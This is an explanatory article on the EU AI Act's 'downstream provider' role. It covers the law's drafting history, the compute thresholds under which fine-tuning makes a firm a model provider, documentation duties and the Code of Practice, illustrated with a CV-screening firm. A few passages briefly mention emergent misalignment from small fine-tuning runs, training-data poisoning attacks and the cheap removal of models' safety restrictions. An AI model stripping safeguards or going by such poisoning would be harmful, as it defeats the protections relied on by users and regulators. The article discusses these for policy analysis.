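# The downstream provider under the EU AI Act

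## How the Act came to define a downstream provider, 2021 to 2024

In the European Union's AI Act, a downstream provider is a company or other body that builds an AI system around an AI model and offers the system under its own name. The Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. Many downstream providers rent or download a model from a company such as OpenAI, Google or Mistral instead of training their own, then add instructions, data and an interface, and sell the result. The Act puts duties on both companies, and most disputes about the role concern how to divide responsibility between them.

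The example throughout is a small firm that sells CV-screening software. An employer uploads applications and the software ranks the applicants. The ranking comes from another company's large language model, which the firm reaches through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets its software send text to the model and get text back. The firm has no copy of the model and cannot inspect it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, so the tool will have to meet the strictest requirements the Act places on any lawful product.

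### A law about uses

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI systems according to their use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones such as recruitment, required disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and imposed no new obligations on most other AI systems.

Nearly all the duties fell on two parties, the provider and the "user", as Engler and Renda (2022) explained in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The user, which the final Act calls the deployer, is the organisation that puts the system to work. The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, govern its data, document it, make it accurate and robust, and take it through a conformity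 assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements. The user mainly had to follow the instructions, keep records and watch for malfunctions.

The 2021 draft suited a company that trained a model for one job and sold the finished tool, but it suited the CV-screening firm much less well. It did not mention general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. High-risk status depended on a system's intended purpose, so a model with no particular purpose could not be high-risk. Engler and Renda concluded that the developers of such models would "usually, perhaps almost always, be exempt". Whichever firm gave the model a high-risk job would have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

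Engler and Renda judged that a firm with only API access would find it very difficult, and at times "functionally impossible", to meet the high-risk requirements. An outside developer cannot examine the model directly or alter it, except perhaps by fine-tuning (further training on additional data). Thorough and repeated testing also gets expensive, because API prices rise with the amount of data sent. Engler and Renda reasoned from these limits and cited no firms that had tried and failed. They also counted red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) among the things an API customer could hardly do, but developers now routinely do it through APIs. Customers still cannot see the training data or the model's internals.

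Engler and Renda also made the broader criticism that the draft assumed one provider supplying one user directly. They sorted the market into seven arrangements, including bespoke contracting, fine-tuning by a second company and the combination of several models in one product. They found that it could be unclear who the provider was in five of the seven.

### From exemption to separate rules for models

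The Council of the EU, made up of member-state ministers, first moved to confirm the exemption. On 29 November 2021, its Slovenian presidency proposed an article under which selling general-purpose AI would not by itself trigger any requirement. A firm that used such a system for a high-risk purpose would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

The French presidency reversed course in its text of 13 May 2022. The developer of any general-purpose system that might be used in a high-risk product would itself have to meet many of the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. Small and medium-sized developers were exempt. Others could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. The CV-screening firm would still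 have been the provider of a high-risk tool, but the model company would have had duties of its own.

Supporters of this text pointed to the original developers' resources. Many in Parliament and among the member states expected these developers to be technology giants, richer and better informed than the firms building on their models. Engler and Renda answered that even a rich and careful developer cannot foresee every product that others will make from its model, so a separate assessment for each foreseeable use could be impossible. Even if a model passed such an assessment, a recruitment tool built on it might still be unsound.

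Engler and Renda based their proposal on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", which places responsibility on whoever can most effectively spot and reduce a risk. With general-purpose AI, that knowledge is split between the developer, who understands the model, and the downstream firm, which understands the use and can monitor it. They therefore wanted the two to share information through documentation, continued cooperation after launch and a voluntary code of conduct for model developers. They also wanted the law to discourage API access for high-risk uses. The final Act contains a documentation duty and provides for a code of practice, but it does not discourage the API arrangement on which the CV-screening firm depends.

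The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept the principle that high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to specify how in later legislation. The April 2022 draft report by Parliament's committees had not changed the Commission's approach to general-purpose AI, but the position Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 went further than the Council's. It put duties directly on the makers of "foundation models", whatever others later built with them. One duty was to write documentation that would help downstream providers comply.

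In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for models. Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have a short list of duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk" once their training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, would have additional duties. The older rules for systems still applied to the company that made the system, so negotiators needed a term for a provider whose system incorporated a model.

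### The words of Article 3(68)

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, lists "downstream provider" last of its 68 terms. It defines a downstream provider as "a provider of an AI system" that "integrates an AI model", whether the model is "provided by themselves and vertically integrated" or comes from another entity "based on contractual relations".

*Provider* has its usual meaning in the Act, which is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, for money or free. If the CV-screening firm hires a contractor to write all its code, the firm is still the provider. An employer that builds a screening tool for its own staff to use is a deployer, and it is also a provider because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

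In the definition, *an AI model* means any model, general-purpose or not. A company that trains a small model to score loan applications and sells a product built around it is therefore a downstream provider, like the CV-screening firm. The label changes little for that company, because Article 53 requires only providers of general-purpose models to hand over documentation.

The words about vertical integration extend the definition to large AI companies that build products on their own models. OpenAI is the provider of its GPT models and also the downstream provider of ChatGPT, which it builds on them. Under *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles and guide their reading, a company that puts its own general-purpose model into a system it markets has also placed the model on the market. It therefore owes both sets of duties. An exception covers models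 used purely for internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from spring 2025, makes clear that this exception does not extend to systemic-risk models.

The phrase about contractual relations is less clear when a firm downloads a model with openly available parameters. The firm may never sign anything or speak to the developer, though a court could well treat the licence as a contract. The drafters probably meant to cover both in-house and outside models, not to exclude a third group. Otherwise, the definition would leave out firms that build on free models while including everyone else who builds on a model.

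In the running example, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The CV-screening firm is the provider of a high-risk AI system and, because it integrates a model, also a downstream provider. The employer is the deployer. If the model company also sells a chat assistant, it is the downstream provider of that assistant. The assistant is a general-purpose AI system, meaning a system that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. Under Article 25, a deployer that rebrands a high-risk system can become its provider.

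### Where the model ends and the system begins

All of this depends on the difference between a model and a system. Under *Recital 97*, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when further components are added, "such as for example a user interface". The recital also lists APIs among the ways to place a model on the market. So the model company in the example supplies a model, and the CV-screening firm turns it into a system by adding the upload page, the written instructions to the model and the ranked list.

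The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance well beyond the EU. They screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, compared with 43 of models. Most of the official definitions go back to the OECD, which has not used "model" consistently. In 2019 it described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings. By 2024 a single OECD memorandum used the word in five senses, from a component of the system to any function that turns inputs into outputs. In the same memorandum, the OECD says its definition of an AI system deliberately leaves liability aside. The EU's definition closely follows the OECD's, even though the Act has to divide duties between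 companies and the OECD wrote its definition for other purposes.

Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus additional components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. If regulators adopted this distinction, the CV-screening firm could tell fairly easily whether it was changing the model or the system. Its written instructions, its store of job descriptions and the filter that checks the rankings all lie outside the model, so changes to them are changes to the system. Further training changes the parameters and therefore the model, and a firm that retrains a model with enough computing power can become a model provider itself.

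API access is harder to classify. A company that provides a model through an API often runs its own filters and hidden instructions around it. Going by components, the CV-screening firm is then buying more than a model, yet the recital treats an API as a way of supplying a model. If a filter on the model company's side distorts the rankings, the definitions alone do not settle whether the rules for models or the rules for systems apply to that filter.

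Two disputes have involved the same boundary between a model and the application built on it. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training, and let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy applied to the service, while the data may have stayed embedded in the underlying model, GPT-3.5. In China, a court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added elicited the material. Neither case arose under the AI Act, so although they are evidence that the boundary can decide who is held responsible, they don't show where an EU court would draw it.

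### What model providers owe, and from when

Article 53 sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, with some relief for open-source releases:

- It must keep technical documentation of the model and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, or to national authorities on request.
- It must make information about the model available to downstream providers.
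- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

The second duty is the one the CV-screening firm can use directly. It took effect well before the firm's own high-risk duties will. The EU also moved several dates in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table combines those changes with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

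| Date | What applies | Effect of the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | None |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions | Date unchanged; literacy duty softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers; supervisory bodies | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency for chatbots and synthetic content; enforcement of the model rules | Extra time for some existing generative systems |
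| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child abuse material; existing generative systems must mark their output | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply | None |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including recruitment | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

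The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The CV-screening firm's duties now start 28 months after the model company's, instead of 12. The firm can use that time to collect documentation and test its tool. It may also have less reason to hurry than the table suggests. If the tool is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once the firm significantly changes its design. If the tool is meant for public authorities, though, the firm must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

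## When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider under the 2025 guidelines

Under Recital 97, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but no article of the Act specifies how much a firm has to change another company's model before it counts as a model provider. If any fine-tuning were enough, the CV-screening firm would take on the four Article 53 duties as soon as it retrained its model, on top of its duties for the tool. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, so the firm could meet them by, for example, adding its new data sources to the existing documentation.

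In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), Hacker and Holweg argue that Recital 109 probably covers anyone who modifies a model, because the original developer often doesn't know that someone else has fine-tuned it. The recital could also be read to cover only original developers that update their own models, in which case outside firms would never become model providers. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The resulting chatbot is not a high-risk system, so on the narrow reading nobody would have to assess the dangers of the altered model.

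The European Commission assumed early on that firms could become providers by modifying models that others developed. In its questions and answers of spring 2025, it called the exact circumstances in which this happens "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications", since so many organisations and individuals modify such models. It gave a draft answer that April and a final one in July.

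### From a fixed limit to a relative one

Both answers rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed fixed limits. The Commission would presume that a text or image model was general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. A "downstream modifier", its term for a firm that changes another company's model, would become a model provider if it used more than a third of that amount, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. It would take on the extra duties for a systemic-risk model only if it used a third of 10^25 FLOP.

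The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared on 18 July. They raised the threshold for a general-purpose model to 10^23 FLOP, because several of the small models on which the old figure was based came from academic and non-profit research groups. They also dropped the fixed limits for modifiers. A modifier now becomes a model provider only if it causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used for the original model.

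The Commission made the limit relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger. Under a fixed limit, a firm adapting a large model would therefore become a provider after training on far less data than a firm adapting a small one. The Commission used the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, to support ignoring minor changes. The guide says a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls".

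The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission reserved the right to revise the test as technology changes, but its answers to frequently asked questions still gave the same test and figures in April 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of AI Office guidance, the office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers where talks fall short.

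### The arithmetic for a 70-billion-parameter model

A firm may estimate compute by any method it judges accurate to within 30%. For many large language models, the European Commission offers a simple approximation, in which a token is a word or part of a word:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the CV-screening firm stops renting its model and downloads one with 70 billion parameters, which the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The firm then fine-tunes the model on a million old applications of about 1,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total. This takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

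To reach the threshold, the firm would need 5 trillion tokens, the equivalent of 5 billion applications. The number of parameters is the same in both runs and cancels out, so a firm that retrains the whole model exceeds the threshold if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

Developers do not always disclose how much compute they used to train the original model. If the firm cannot be expected to know this figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The 70-billion-parameter model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the lower threshold applies unless the Commission has designated it as a systemic-risk model for other reasons.

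| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Fine-tuning data needed to reach it with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 draft, model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^21 | 7.9 billion tokens |
| July 2025, original compute known | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion tokens |
| July 2025 fallback, model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion tokens |
| July 2025 fallback, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion tokens |

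In this example, the threshold is 63 times lower if the firm can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the developer used. The CV-screening firm is below the threshold in both cases, since even the fallback threshold would let it train on 79 million applications without becoming a model provider. The difference matters more to a company that trains the model on, for example, 100 billion tokens of text in a new language, which adds less than 1% to the original training. That company is far below the threshold if it knows or can estimate the developer's compute, but above the fallback threshold if it can't.

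The fallback is nearly always stricter than a threshold based on the real figure would be, because a model normally has to exceed 10^23 FLOP to count as general-purpose and 10^25 to count as a systemic risk. A missing figure therefore puts the modifier at a disadvantage, even though the developer is the one that has it, so the modifier has good reason to ask for it. The modifier can also try to estimate the figure, either from the numbers of parameters and training tokens or by multiplying the number of chips the developer used by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. Anyone who downloads a model can find out how many parameters it has, but the developer may not have published the number of tokens.

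The two fallbacks, which apply when the original model's compute is unknown, are also oddly far apart. A firm can use a hundred times as much compute to adapt a systemic-risk model as to adapt a lesser one before it counts as a provider. The Commission explains why it made the main test relative, but not why the fallbacks differ this much.

### What follows on either side of the threshold

A firm that crosses the threshold with an ordinary general-purpose model takes on a reduced version of the model provider's duties. Its documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. These duties apply even if the firm supplies the modified model only inside its own product.

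The duties are much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model poses systemic risk too. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In April, the Commission said the modifier would have to redo this risk assessment for the whole modified model. The July text does not repeat that statement, but it applies Recital 109's limit only to the Article 53 duties.

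The July section on modifiers also omits a rule from the April draft. That rule would have applied the systemic-risk duties to a firm whose fine-tuning pushed a model's total compute past 10^25 FLOP, if the firm knew or should have known the original amount. Hacker and Holweg had welcomed the rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the duties by splitting development between them. Without it, a model that starts above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP can pass 10^25 through a modification that uses less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, even though it would not meet the numerical criterion.

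A modifier below the threshold has no model provider duties. It still has any duties that come with its system, and high-risk systems are subject to a separate test of substantial modification. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must update the model's documentation after a smaller change. Orrick thinks this implies that the original provider remains responsible, even though it did not make the change. That would be hard to carry out for a downloaded model, because the original provider may not know that the modified version exists.

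When a firm fine-tunes a model through an API, the parameters usually stay on the model company's servers. For these arrangements, the Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and control over the parameters may be an important factor. If the CV-screening firm uploads its applications to the model company's fine-tuning service, it may therefore not count as the modifier, however much data it sends.

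A firm that stays below the threshold can still be sued for damages. The Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability law. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2026, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want the two regimes to match, so that every new model provider is also a new manufacturer. They add that a firm that is neither may still face ordinary negligence claims, or discrimination claims that require no proof of fault.

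### Becoming a model provider without any training

A firm can also become a model provider without changing the model. When a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another firm builds it into a system that it sells inside the EU, the European Commission normally treats the developer as the model's provider from the moment the system goes on sale. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the model's use in systems meant for the EU market, the firm that built the system becomes the model's provider.

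This route has no compute threshold, and Recital 109 does not reduce the firm's duties because there is no modification to limit them to. The firm would apparently have to document a model it did not train and summarise training data it may never have seen. If the model posed systemic risk, the firm would also owe the safety duties. A small firm could hardly do this without the developer's help. For the CV-screening firm, a licence clause that rules out use in the EU therefore matters far more than the size of its fine-tuning run.

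Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm could also become a model provider by putting its own name on an existing model, by analogy with the Act's rule on rebranded high-risk systems. On their reading, a firm that offered its staff GPT-4 under the name "PromptCompany-GPT" would be a model provider, but could avoid this by choosing a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT". The Commission's examples of model providers don't include such a case.

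### Whether compute is the right measure

The Commission defends the one-third test mainly because it is easy to apply. The CV-screening firm, for example, can do it with one multiplication. Many firms have to work out whether they are model providers, and in April the Commission judged that benchmarks were still too immature to decide the question reliably. It conceded that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. In its questions and answers on the July guidelines, the Commission said that modifiers would become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so that most developers could build on existing models without an excessive burden. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* noted that many EU businesses do not develop their own models.

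artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* raises the main objection to the one-third threshold, which is that some modifications can substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks without much compute. It also stresses that the test is whether the change is significant, and that the one-third figure is only indicative. On paper, then, a drastic change below the threshold could still make a firm a model provider. But the Commission says in its questions and answers that this happens "specifically when" a firm uses more than a third of the original compute, and most firms will understandably treat the figure as a strict cutoff.

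Some evidence supports the objection. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They also cite attacks in which small interventions, such as planting malicious training data, do great harm. They ran no experiments themselves. The research they cite establishes that small runs can make a model less safe, which refutes the assumption that a small run is always a small change. It doesn't show how often ordinary commercial fine-tuning makes a model less safe.

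Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong, borrowed from engineering. A firm would become a model provider if it crossed the threshold or if the check revealed a major risk. They were responding to the April consultation, but they describe its limit as a third of the original model's compute, which is the July rule, so most of their argument carries over. They apply their test to different kinds of modification:

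| Modification | Under the one-third test | Hacker and Holweg's view |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions, or retrieval of the firm's own documents | No training, so nothing to count | Usually no model duties, unless the risk is major |
| Light fine-tuning | Far below the threshold | Depends on the data; biased or hateful material could trigger duties |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Can exceed the threshold | Generally makes the firm a model provider |
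| Editing parameters to remove safety restrictions | Usually below | Typically makes the firm a model provider |
| Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one | Training of the larger model need not count | Generally creates a new model |

Their approach fits the risks better, but it is much harder to apply. They accept that testing every fine-tuned model in full would overburden small firms, and they present the scan as the moderate option. Yet it sets no clear limit on which firms count as model providers. In one of their examples, a firm fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. They would treat the firm as a model provider because it could have foreseen the danger from the data. The same reasoning could apply to many firms that train on text about real people. The scan would also attach model duties to some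 instructions and document collections, which are not part of the model under Sun and colleagues' proposed distinction between models and systems.

A firm that became the provider of an ordinary model would have to meet the Article 53 duties, which include no safety testing. If the maker of the CV-screening tool had fine-tuned on biased hiring decisions, those duties would do little for the applicants. The high-risk rules for the tool address that problem more directly. Hacker and Holweg similarly conclude that the maker of a customised chatbot that evaluates CVs is probably the provider of a high-risk system but not of a model.

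The objection has more force for systemic-risk models, where provider status does bring safety duties. In April the European Commission assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. That is hard to reconcile with how little it can cost to remove a model's safety restrictions. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can control what customers do to it and may remain responsible for the result. But if the developer releases the parameters for download, another company can remove the safeguards, stay far below the threshold and owe none of the systemic-risk duties for the version it distributes.

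The test may also cover more firms as methods change. The European Commission expected few modifications to meet it in 2025 and called the test "primarily forward-looking". Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial run may have made up 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model built for step-by-step reasoning, which would be two-thirds of the compute used in the initial run. A company that used a comparable share of compute to modify someone else's model would be well over the one-third threshold.

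## What model providers must tell downstream providers since August 2025

Most firms that build on another company's model stay below the one-third threshold and never become model providers. They still need information about the model, and Article 53(1)(b) requires its provider to give them documentation covering part of it. If the CV-screening firm uses a model that was on the market before this duty took effect in August 2025, it cannot insist on the documentation until August 2027.

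The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the article as it stood in July 2026, requires a model provider to draw up documentation for system providers, keep it up to date and make it available. The documentation must contain at least the items in Annex XII. It must also give system providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The Annex XII items may not be enough for this. If the CV-screening firm receives all of them but still cannot tell how well the model reads applications in Polish, the documentation may well fall short.

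Recital 101 of the AI Act mentions obligations under "this or other regulations", which could include data protection law. The article itself covers only obligations under the Act, and a recital cannot widen it.

Model providers must make the documentation available to system providers who "intend to integrate" the model, so the duty begins before integration. The CV-screening firm can ask for the documentation of several models while choosing between them. The Act does not specify how a firm proves its intention, though a serious enquiry about a planned product should presumably be enough.

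### The items in Annex XII

The minimum list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* is short. The table merges two entries that overlap.

| What the model provider must describe | What the CV-screening firm can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of system that can include the model | Whether the developer had anything like ranking job applicants in mind |
| Acceptable use policies | Whether the developer forbids recruitment uses |
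| Release date and methods of distribution | Whether the 2025 or the 2027 deadline is likely to apply, and whether it can download the model |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware or software | How to connect it to the applicant database |
| Versions of relevant software | Which set-up to reproduce when it repeats a test |
| Architecture and number of parameters | The model's rough size, and one of the two numbers needed to estimate training compute |
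| Modality, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether the model accepts scanned CVs, and how many pages fit into one request |
| Licence | Whether it may sell a product built on the model |
| Technical means of integration | The instructions, tools and infrastructure it needs |
| Type, provenance and curation of the data used for training, testing and validation | A first clue to whether the model might favour some applicants over others |

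The list does not require model providers to give downstream providers test results. The file that the model provider keeps for regulators, under Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI, must describe the testing process and include the model's evaluation results. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the file must also give the model's training compute, training time and energy consumption.

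The CV-screening firm doesn't need the energy figures as much as it needs error rates, known failures and any differences in how the model treats men's and women's applications. The firm could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without some test results, but it would have to rely on the general requirement, because no specific item in the annex supports that argument.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to examine almost exactly this case in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Their hypothetical recruitment system uses another company's model, without fine-tuning, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. They turned the high-risk requirements into questions for the system's provider, including whether it has analysed the risks of limited transparency, biased outputs and model updates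 it does not control.

Punzi and colleagues concluded that the Act only partly guarantees the flow of information needed to answer the questions. They compared legal texts and have not yet tried the questions on a working product, so they cannot say how often model companies fill the gaps voluntarily.

### Trade secrets and open models

Article 53(1)(b) applies "without prejudice" to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. This reservation comes before both tests, so a model company might invoke it even against an item in Annex XII. But Article 53(7) requires anyone who obtains the documentation to keep it confidential, which weakens the argument that telling a customer would give a secret away. This duty also means the CV-screening firm may learn things it cannot pass on to the employers who buy its tool.

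Article 53(2) removes the duty for many open models. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the parameters along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The European Commission adds that the developer must not charge for the model. A developer that meets these conditions does not have to prepare the regulators' file or the documentation for downstream providers, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

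If the CV-screening firm downloads the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example under such a licence, the model's developer does not have to give the firm the Annex XII documentation. The firm can test the model as much as it likes on its own machines, which an API customer cannot do. But it cannot learn from the parameters how the developer selected and cleaned the training data, and the developer has no duty to answer questions. The exemption also makes the one-third test harder to apply, because the firms most likely to retrain a model are those that can download it, and many of them have no right to documentation from its developer.

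### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify the format of the documentation or how quickly a company must answer a question. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, specifies both. Oliver and Bommasani (2025) led the work on its Transparency chapter. A company that signs the chapter promises to document its model before release, update the documentation when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years. The chapter does not require the company to warn customers before changing the model.

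Signatories must also publish contact details through which downstream providers can request documentation. If the CV-screening firm needs information beyond the standard documentation to understand the model or comply with the Act, a signatory must provide it within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. Trade secrets remain protected here too.

The chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which signatories may use to record everything in one place. Boxes beside each field show whether the answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The AI Office and national authorities receive their answers only if the AI Office requests them, while downstream providers should get theirs without asking.

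| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Provenance of data, by category | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Methods of cleaning and processing data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
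| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

The ranges for parameters are wide, with one running from 100 billion to 500 billion. Annex XII requires the "number of parameters", so downstream providers arguably get less from the form than the Act requires. The form also doesn't give them the training compute or the amount of training data, the figures a firm would need for the one-third test. The firm could request these as additional information, arguing that it needs them to work out its own legal status, and the model provider could answer that they are confidential.

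For the CV-screening firm, the missing bias field is the most serious gap. The firm will see ticked boxes for web crawling, user data and other sources, plus a general description of how the developer processed the data, but not what the developer did to find bias. The form also doesn't require the developer to state whether the model suits recruitment. The developer may describe the model's intended uses or list only the prohibited ones. If it lists only prohibited uses and recruitment isn't among them, the firm learns only that the use is allowed.

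A national authority inspecting the CV-screening tool can ask the AI Office to obtain the fuller answers from the model company, if it strictly needs them for its work. The authority could then know more about the model than the firm that sells the tool.

Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, counted 26 initial signatories to the code on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign.

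Companies that have not signed the code must still provide the Annex XII documentation unless an exemption applies, but they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The 14-day deadline does not bind them. Signing the code does not prove that a company complies.

### What companies supply in practice

Two large signatories have set up the contact points that the code requires. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is a web form through which a firm can request model documentation. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* is a page where visitors indicate whether they represent the AI Office, a national authority or a downstream provider. Neither page contains the documentation. The code encourages companies to consider publishing it but does not require them to, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the answers are complete. A request form also fits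 poorly with the European Commission's view that providers must make the documentation available proactively.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) examines about 4.2 million repository cards on Hugging Face, the largest platform for distributing models. Developers use these cards to describe their models, datasets and applications. Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, referred to the AI Act in a relevant way. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 94% contained short statements about compliance or responsibility. Some developers declared that they complied and others reminded users in the EU that the Act applied to them, but few explained how they had met any requirement.

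The 0.033% figure is a poor measure of compliance. A card can contain everything in Annex XII without naming the Act, and many of the repositories hold datasets, applications or small specialised models to which Article 53 does not apply. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers say nothing because they rely on the open-source exemption, and that many of them may be wrong to do so. Uploading a model to Hugging Face does not by itself meet the exemption's conditions, and a third of the model repositories had no card.

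Studies of what the cards contain are more informative. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories generated from Hugging Face models. The files were technically valid but often incomplete on intended use, limitations and safety risks. Intended use is the first item in Annex XII, and limitations are central to the general test in Article 53. Mamirov and colleagues, as summarised by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems. Those cards also usually included technical details, but information on safety and interpretability was largely missing.

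A firm that builds on an open model should therefore expect to do much of the testing itself. These studies provide little evidence about OpenAI or Google, which may give customers fuller documentation privately.

### Complaints and fines

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could not penalise a model company that failed to supply documentation, and it promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. The European Commission announced the start of enforcement in a press release on 30 July. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a version of the announcement from 3 August, mentions a dedicated channel for downstream providers to report model companies.

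The right to complain comes from Article 89. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, a complaint must give reasons and include:

- the model provider's point of contact;
- the relevant facts, the provisions concerned and why the downstream provider believes the company broke them;
- any other information the downstream provider considers relevant, including what it has found out for itself.

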